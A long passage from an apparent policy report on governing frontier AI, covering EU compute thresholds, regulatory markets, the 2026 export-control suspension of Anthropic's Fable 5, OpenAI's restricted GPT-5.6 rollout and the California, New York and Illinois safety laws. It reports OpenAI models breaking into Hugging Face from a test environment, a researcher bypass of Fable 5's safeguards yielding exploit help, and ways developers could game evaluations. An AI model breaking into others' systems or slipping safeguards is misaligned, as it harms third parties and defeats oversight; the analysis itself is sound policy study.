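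Developers do this calculation themselves. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. A developer may therefore have to report a model before finishing its training.

The presumption of systemic risk applies without the Commission first having to prove that the model is dangerous, and it brings extra duties, including reporting serious incidents.

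A developer can argue in its notification that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission designates the model, the developer can ask it to reconsider, but only after six months and with new evidence. The developer can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts, though its duties normally still apply during the case.

The developer could stay below the threshold by reducing the model to 100 billion parameters and training it on the same text, which would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. It could then recover the lost performance with methods that use little training computation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that the threshold rewards developers for staying below it even if their models are no less dangerous. A dishonest developer could also report a false total, since the rule relies on developers' own figures.

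The Commission can guard against avoidance by designating models based on their capabilities, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with a tenth of the threshold amount of compute. But officials have to decide on each designation, so this is slower than the compute trigger.

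A test of dangerous behaviour would track risk better than a count of operations, but it would be easier to manipulate. A developer could choose weak tests, make little effort to draw out the model's abilities, or test an early version. An outside body would therefore have to test the version the company plans to use, with enough time and access. *Internal Deployment Gaps* suggests a compromise, which is to limit the total computation a model uses while it runs. This limit would be harder to manipulate but might not track risk.

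*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a moving threshold, modelled on rules that require banks to build extra capital in good times. An index would track how fast capabilities were improving across the leading companies, and developers' duties would tighten during a surge. Developers would find it harder to time releases around a moving threshold than a fixed one, but they might dispute the index. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate under different reasonable choices, so a trigger set at 1.5 could fire or not depending on who designed the index.

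### Expiry dates

An expiry date, or sunset clause, forces lawmakers to review a rule because it lapses unless they renew it. An early version of California's SB 813, a bill on independent testing of AI, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. These bodies would have had to seek renewal every three years, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The enacted version instead requires them to report every year. Even three years is a long time by METR's measure, which doubles between five and six times in that period.

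A duty to review a rule is weaker, because nothing happens if officials delay the review. Xavier recommends reviews every three or six months, which would suit the pace of AI better but could take up much of a small agency's time.

The EU's last-minute postponement of its high-risk rules suggests that a hard deadline can make lawmakers act without making them solve the problem.

The effect of an expiry date depends on which rule lapses if lawmakers fail to agree. Opponents of an expiring safety duty only have to delay its renewal, which is easy in a legislature with many veto points. But when an exemption is due to expire, the companies that benefit from it have a reason to negotiate. The Obernolte–Trahan bill's override of state AI laws would work this way, ending after three years unless Congress extended it.

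### Private regulators in competition

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubt that governments can build the technology needed to regulate AI, even if they hire good engineers. Hadfield and Clark therefore propose regulatory markets. A government would set the outcome it wanted, license private regulators that could achieve it, and require AI companies to hire one of them. These regulators would develop their own tests and tools and could improve them without waiting for a new law.

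The companies could switch between regulators, which would compete on price and efficiency. To stop them from competing on leniency, the government would audit their results and suspend or revoke the licences of those that missed its targets.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to the danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group would license companies whose methods gave "high confidence" that the best available attacks could not get a model to provide such help. The group would judge each company's methods case by case at first, and over time it could turn those judgements into more specific requirements.

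The proposal could also help developers that sell in many countries. Each country could set its own targets and license the private regulators that met them. A developer could then choose one regulator with licences in several markets, so governments would not have to agree on a single set of rules.

The proposal is least convincing for frontier AI, where private regulators may have too few customers. If three regulators each had two developers paying equal fees, a regulator that upset one client could lose half its revenue. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies could not sustain a competitive market, and that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They hope that rivals would report the cheating, but a government would still need enough expertise to check.

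How the government pays private regulators matters too. *Both eyes open* (2023) models the market as a game in which AI companies and regulators learn which strategies benefit them most. It finds that a bounty for catching unsafe behaviour can backfire, because companies adjust to the amount of checking and regulators lose their reason to improve. It recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught. This again requires the government to be able to find what the regulators missed.

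*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites researchers who recommend private audits where risks are low, the information is not very sensitive and there are many systems to check. These conditions fit CV-screening software better than frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says private auditors may also turn down the most dangerous models for fear of being sued, and suggests carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

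No American state has yet built the full system. In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to set up a framework for independent verification organisations by 2028. But the framework is voluntary for developers, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill. Illinois does require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would make audits compulsory and require auditors to hold federal licences (DLA Piper, 2026). Virginia legislators considered a bill to license verification organisations, but the state enacted only a study of the idea.

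### Regulators that use AI

Regulators could also use AI to test models, read incident reports and watch for changes after release. This would mainly help them notice problems sooner, without giving them any new power to act on them.

Finance offers a precedent, though it has developed slowly. Governments demanded far more data from banks after the 2008 crisis, and banks bought software to supply it. In 2014 the Bank of England's chief economist imagined regulators tracking the world's flow of money on a set of monitors, almost in real time. Hadfield and Clark report that some experiments with this kind of supervision had begun by 2021. Regulators of AI would have a harder job, because a payment is easier to record and classify than a model's behaviour.

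Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga argue in *Agile AI governance* that Singapore's AI Verify toolkit, which tests AI systems for bias, toxicity and other faults, shows that standard testing is feasible for a whole country. (Banifatemi works for Cognizant, which sells AI monitoring.) The toolkit is less useful as evidence about frontier dangers, because a test for toxic language cannot show whether a model can break out of a secure computer system.

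METR's investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face is a closer example. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI computation, which OpenAI supplied free of charge. METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A related model may share the blind spots of the one it examines, and an investigator that needs a company's credits depends on its goodwill, though this does not mean the findings were wrong. A public regulator could reduce both problems by buying its own computing power and using models from several developers.

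Automation also cannot fix a bad test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. An AI system could run a flawed evaluation thousands of times and produce a result that is precise but wrong. For now, it is safer for AI systems to search for problems and for officials to check the evidence before restricting a model.

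### Speed and exposure to pressure

An agency that can act quickly is also easy to lobby. A company has to persuade many legislators to weaken a statute, but it may need to persuade only one office to delay an investigation or raise a threshold. With an automatic trigger, lobbyists have no official to persuade when a model meets the test. They can still lobby lawmakers while the test is being chosen, but they have to do so before anyone knows exactly which models it will cover.

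Automatic rules make mistakes that a sensible official would correct. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test classifies 90% of both dangerous and safe models correctly. It will catch nine dangerous models and miss one, but it will also flag nine safe ones, so half the flagged models are harmless. An official with discretion could clear those nine, but a company could pressure the same official to clear a dangerous one.

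Whether a trigger should take effect automatically depends on what it does. If it only requires more testing, a false alarm wastes some money and perhaps a few weeks, so lawmakers can make it automatic. If it bans a model, a false alarm could cost a company billions and deprive people of a useful product, so an official should usually review the result first. The model can stay under temporary restrictions during the review. A fixed deadline would prevent the company from gaining by delay and the agency from avoiding a decision.

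Lawmakers can also make it easier to tighten a rule than to relax it. For example, an agency could impose a testing requirement immediately but have to consult the public before removing one. This would make it harder for companies to get rules weakened, but it could help large companies burden smaller rivals.

Publishing the reasons for a decision makes it easier to spot one that follows a company's request without good evidence. A short explanation might take a few days to write, while full public consultation in the United States takes months because agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days for comments and then have to respond to them. In an emergency, an agency could act first and publish its reasons within a month, leaving out details that would help attackers.

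Independent funding causes almost no delay once it exists, but legislators first have to agree on it. They could charge developers a levy under a fixed formula, so that no company could punish the agency by withholding money. Some ties to industry would remain, because agencies, auditors and companies recruit from the same small group of experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's frontier AI law, had one writer who has since joined Anthropic and one adviser who has joined OpenAI. Waiting periods between such jobs would reduce the conflict of interest but might make it harder for agencies to hire.

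Judicial review can correct captured or careless agencies, but a case may last for years. The delay matters less if the rule stays in force while the court considers it, as it normally does in the EU. American courts can suspend a rule during a case, and since 2024 they have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A broad American law written to let an agency adapt its rules may therefore lead to a lawsuit over each change. Congress can reduce that risk by stating plainly which thresholds and tests the agency may change, but it then has to anticipate more of how the technology will develop.

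## Emergency orders by the executive

Even rules designed to change quickly need a legislature to create them, and Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. In June 2026 the Trump administration acted without such a law. A letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit its newest model to about 20 organisations that the government had approved.

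### The order of 2 June

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to its tests in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on 5 May 2026, according to Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). The agreements are voluntary, so they let CAISI tell a company what it has found but not stop a release.

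On 2 June Trump signed an executive order meant to make early government access to models with advanced hacking abilities more regular. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model qualifies while still working on it. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, then give early access to other "trusted partners", which the two choose together. The public may have to wait longer than the partners.

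The order bars its use to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies face no penalty for staying out, but those that do may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so a model unusually good at biology but poor at hacking would not qualify.

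According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change from the draft Trump had declined to sign less than two weeks earlier was a cut in the government's access from 90 days to 30. The cut favoured developers and fixed no obvious legal problem, which makes industry influence more plausible but doesn't show who asked for the change.

Agencies had 60 days to design the system, so it was not ready for either of the June cases.

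### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public and has strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American and British government testers had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and no tester had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

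Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower weakness. They got past some of the safeguards, and Fable 5 identified several software flaws and showed how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and acted only after it refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models could match the results.

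At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were offline by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank.

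Lutnick eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he exempted a group of trusted partners, which let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The government still had influence over Mythos 5 after the legal order ended. Anthropic kept working with officials to expand access, and on 9 July Quartz reported that the model was still restricted to a narrow set of American organisations.

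Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but the government's letter contained no specific evidence to check its claims against. Officials could reasonably have feared that a narrow bypass would lead to a wider one, and nobody could have ruled that out in an afternoon. Still, that fear better justifies a few days of testing than an 18-day withdrawal.

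### GPT-5.6 and the list of approved customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June after previewing it with the government for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). At the government's request, OpenAI first gave access to about 20 companies. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI described a less formal process in which it shared names and officials gave feedback.

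OpenAI's tests had placed the strongest version, Sol, below the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that Sol found the beginnings of an attack in tests with the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

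OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The company accepted the process as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

Officials gave conflicting accounts of their role. Axios' *Scoop* on the broad release quotes a White House official as saying "No such permission is required or granted". But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The accounts may differ because only Anthropic had been under a legal order. Still, a developer planning its next release could not tell from these statements whether it needed approval.

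### Whether using a model is an export

American export law usually works through public lists of controlled goods and technologies. But the Commerce Department can also privately notify a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule.

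The letters can go out quickly partly because few people have to agree to them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the Anthropic directive had not gone through an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, did not have to approve it.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce regulation allows licence requirements where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Both grounds are somewhat relevant to a model that is very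 good at hacking. But the directive applied to every foreign person, including a British student in Boston.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. Rozenshtein considers what Commerce might control. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5. A control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the weakness. A model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone develop cyberattack tools that the law already covers, but the letter applied to the models as a whole rather than to particular answers.

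In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department issued advisory opinions that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce lacked the power to control it.

Commerce could argue that access amounts to a transfer because of distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction isn't enough, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be.

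No court has settled the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned. The government can use the same theory again, and the next company to receive a letter will have no precedent to rely on.

Export controls can work on software when the developer controls access to it. Anthropic ran the models through servers and cloud services where it could cut off access, and they were unavailable within hours. R Street's objection that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks, is therefore too broad. The objection is much stronger for open-weight models, which nobody can recall and which may fall under an exemption for widely disseminated software. The executive's power is strongest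 over developers who have kept control of their models, which are also the easiest models to fix after release.

### What the interventions changed

There is strong evidence that both interventions steered the models' availability. Anthropic had no commercial reason to withdraw a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI said it would have preferred a different kind of release. But the delays were short, since 18 days is less than a tenth of the doubling time in METR's long-run trend.

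The known changes to the models were modest. Anthropic did not report any change to the underlying model. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified such a long withdrawal.

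Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. He may be right, but outsiders would need to know what the changes were to judge whether they made GPT-5.6 safer.

The effect on company conduct may last longer. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Lutnick lifted the controls in exchange for Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers and provide computing power for their research. Some of this continued nearly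 two years of cooperation, so the directive did not cause all of it.

The episode also gave other developers a reason to cooperate. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they did not cooperate voluntarily. This may help explain why OpenAI accepted an approved customer list that it disliked. However, OpenAI had begun showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the Anthropic directive, so the evidence that the directive made it more cooperative is only partial.

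Cooperation with Washington has not guaranteed access for other governments. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, would not get to test the two companies' new models. Whatever the reason, the change leaves fewer independent testers to catch problems that American officials miss.

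### Secrecy and unequal treatment

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the records and sued. The 132 pages it received revealed very little, according to Marcus' *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

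The government has good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them and avoid the covered category, and attackers could learn which abilities worried the government most. But these reasons do not apply to basic procedure, such as who makes a decision, how long it takes and how to challenge it. The June order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Keeping the whole framework private also helps the three large companies that saw a draft, because they can plan for requirements that smaller competitors have to guess.

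Decisions made in private also make it harder to rule out favouritism. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over the military use of its models. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) later called the government's record in that case "slim". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive. Commerce did not impose similar controls on other models that, according to Anthropic, could find the same flaws. During the GPT-5.6 review, OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company.

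At least some of this has innocent explanations. Officials restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later, so Anthropic was not the only target. Fable 5 was already public when Amazon reported the weakness, while officials could ask OpenAI to delay a model it had not yet released. Anthropic had also said publicly that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous for broad release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect the government to believe it.

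A published standard would make it easier to choose between these explanations, because anyone could check whether both companies' models violated it. Without one, companies also don't know how strong their safeguards have to be. Anthropic warned that if any narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

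Another objection is that the government intervened only at release. Neither intervention stopped a company from training its next model, although the Anthropic directive did keep foreign employees from using the current ones. The reply is that a model's hacking abilities become much more dangerous once strangers can use them, so release is a sensible time to act. That is true of criminals misusing a public model, but a review before release can come too late for dangers that arise inside the company. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, and developers already use unreleased models to speed up AI research.

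### Turning improvisation into a procedure

The June dispute was partly about how serious a bypass has to be before the government should act. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a bypass on how much more it lets users do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models produced the same results. A bypass already circulating online that worked on the first try for many kinds of attack would score much higher. Since developers are drafting the scale, the government should check the scores itself and decide which ones justify a restriction.

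Under the June order, the NSA's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, though government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. The federation also wants the government to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or software company can tell whether it qualifies for early access.

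With a severity scale and independent testers, an emergency order could follow a fixed sequence. Officials would give the company written evidence and a day or two to respond, unless attacks were already under way. They could then disable the affected functions or limit access to vetted users, and withdraw the whole model only if that failed. Independent testers would examine the fix by a set date, after which the restriction would lapse unless officials published reasons for extending it. Under this procedure, Fable 5 might have lost some cybersecurity functions for a week and stayed available for everything else.

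The administration could adopt much of this without new legislation. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could also publish an export control covering any model above stated technical limits, which would treat developers more equally than private letters do. But the courts would still have to decide whether remote access is an export. The June order also gives companies no rights they can enforce against the government, and a later president could revoke any procedure this one adopts.

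Only Congress could settle the government's authority and guarantee a right of appeal. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for giving the government power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

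## State law, courts and liability when national legislation stalls

State legislatures can regulate frontier AI without waiting for Congress, and courts can make a developer pay for harm even where no legislature has acted. Three states have already passed frontier-safety laws, and Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models.

### The three state laws

California passed the first state frontier AI safety law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois became the third state in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls these the three strongest state laws of their kind so far. The sponsors also concede that AI will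 probably advance faster than government now acts.

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it covers some of the training that makes reasoning models strong. It excludes the computation a model uses when it answers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties.

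These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. This last duty covers unreleased models, which a review at release would miss.

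The frameworks must address "catastrophic risk", which California defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). The harm must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. New York and Illinois use almost the same wording.

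| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
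| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration and fee | No | Yes | Yes |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a later start for frameworks, though most summaries mention only the delay to audits. Fees in New York and Illinois pay for the regulator's work, so neither office depends entirely on a yearly vote for its budget. New York's office can also write further rules, a power California's law does not give its agency.

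None of the three laws lets an official block a dangerous model. New York's original version prohibited a release that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts. That version also required yearly audits and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The March 2026 amendments removed the prohibition and the audits and cut the maximum fine by 90%. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul had reportedly threatened a veto unless the legislature adopted California's text.

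California's SB 53 was a compromise that followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. That fits corrosive capture, but legislators were also responding to objections with some merit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that critics of SB 1047 had warned that a fixed computing threshold would become obsolete and miss smaller, more efficient models. That objection is a much better explanation for changing the threshold than for dropping liability.

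The fines are small for large developers. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that just qualifies as large, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion in revenue. But prosecutors can seek penalties for several violations, and an investigation could hurt a company's reputation.

States have at least been quick, partly because they asked for less. SB 53 took 359 days from introduction to taking effect, or 1.8 doublings at METR's long-run rate, compared with 9.8 for the EU's rules from proposal to enforcement. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, the earlier bill that failed, it took 694 days, or 3.5 doublings.

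### What SB 53 has changed so far

The law's first public test came six weeks after it took effect. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had checked the Seoul pledges, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

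OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came together with the ability to act alone over long periods. It also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The state attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing California's laws, but it did not commit to any action in this case. A company that writes its own rules can write them loosely, and a prosecutor then has to prove that it violated wording with two plausible meanings. The law does at least give the attorney general a reason to argue about that wording, whereas before 2026 a violation would only have been a broken promise.

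The more serious case came in July, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state judged the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. The definition in the Illinois law, which is closely modelled on California's, shows why. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI system can therefore break into another company's computers without its developer having to report it, so New York's and Illinois's shorter reporting deadlines may not help with the next such case.

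This is an odd gap in a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote describes the approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check it. The report also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Near misses are much more common than disasters, and aviation regulators learn a great deal from them.

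The incident changed the politics. In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

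Companies have also adjusted their governance documents. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions a developer that expressly designed its new governance framework to match all three state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. By the standard used for the earlier pledges, this is only partial evidence of steering, because no public evidence shows that a state law caused a developer to train a model differently or hold one back.

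### The campaign to displace the state laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Support for state regulation was weaker than that margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading advocate, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. Many senators objected to overriding state laws without replacing them, so they could still support an override that comes with a federal standard.

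In an executive order of December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept such laws. New York Governor Hochul still signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026).

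A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Preemption requires an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation based on one, so the task force has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. It could argue that a single state may not regulate the whole country's commerce, but that argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. A lawsuit could have a better chance against a provision that forces a company to publish opinions it does not hold, because the First Amendment limits compelled speech.

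The White House also urged Congress to act, and in June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. It would create a federal duty to publish safety frameworks, which answers the objection raised in 2025. It would also override state laws for three years. If the override took effect during 2027, Illinois's audits would not begin on time, and New York's rules would lapse within a year of starting.

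The best argument for a federal override is that fifty legislatures could impose fifty conflicting sets of rules, and that national security is a federal responsibility. The frontier AI laws show little of that conflict, because New York and Illinois copied most of their text from California's. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes an emerging de facto national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds bills in Michigan and Massachusetts built around the same published frameworks. The laws' deadlines differ, but a company can meet them all by using the shortest one everywhere. Conflict is a stronger concern for state laws on hiring, insurance or chatbots, which vary more.

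New York and California let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by meeting equivalent federal ones. Illinois goes further and lets developers comply with federal rules instead of its whole law, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. Congress could therefore displace much of the Illinois law without a preemption clause by passing a rule at least as strict.

When Governor JB Pritzker signed that law, he complained that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The November elections then gave Democrats control of the next Congress. A bill that overrides state laws will probably need stronger federal duties to win their votes, but Trump could veto it if he thinks those duties are too strong. The veto points that kept Congress from passing a safety law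 now partly protect the state laws. However, the outgoing Congress sits until early January and could attach an override to a must-pass bill, as supporters tried to do with the defence bill in late 2025. Unless Congress overrides them first, New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January.

### How liability could steer a developer

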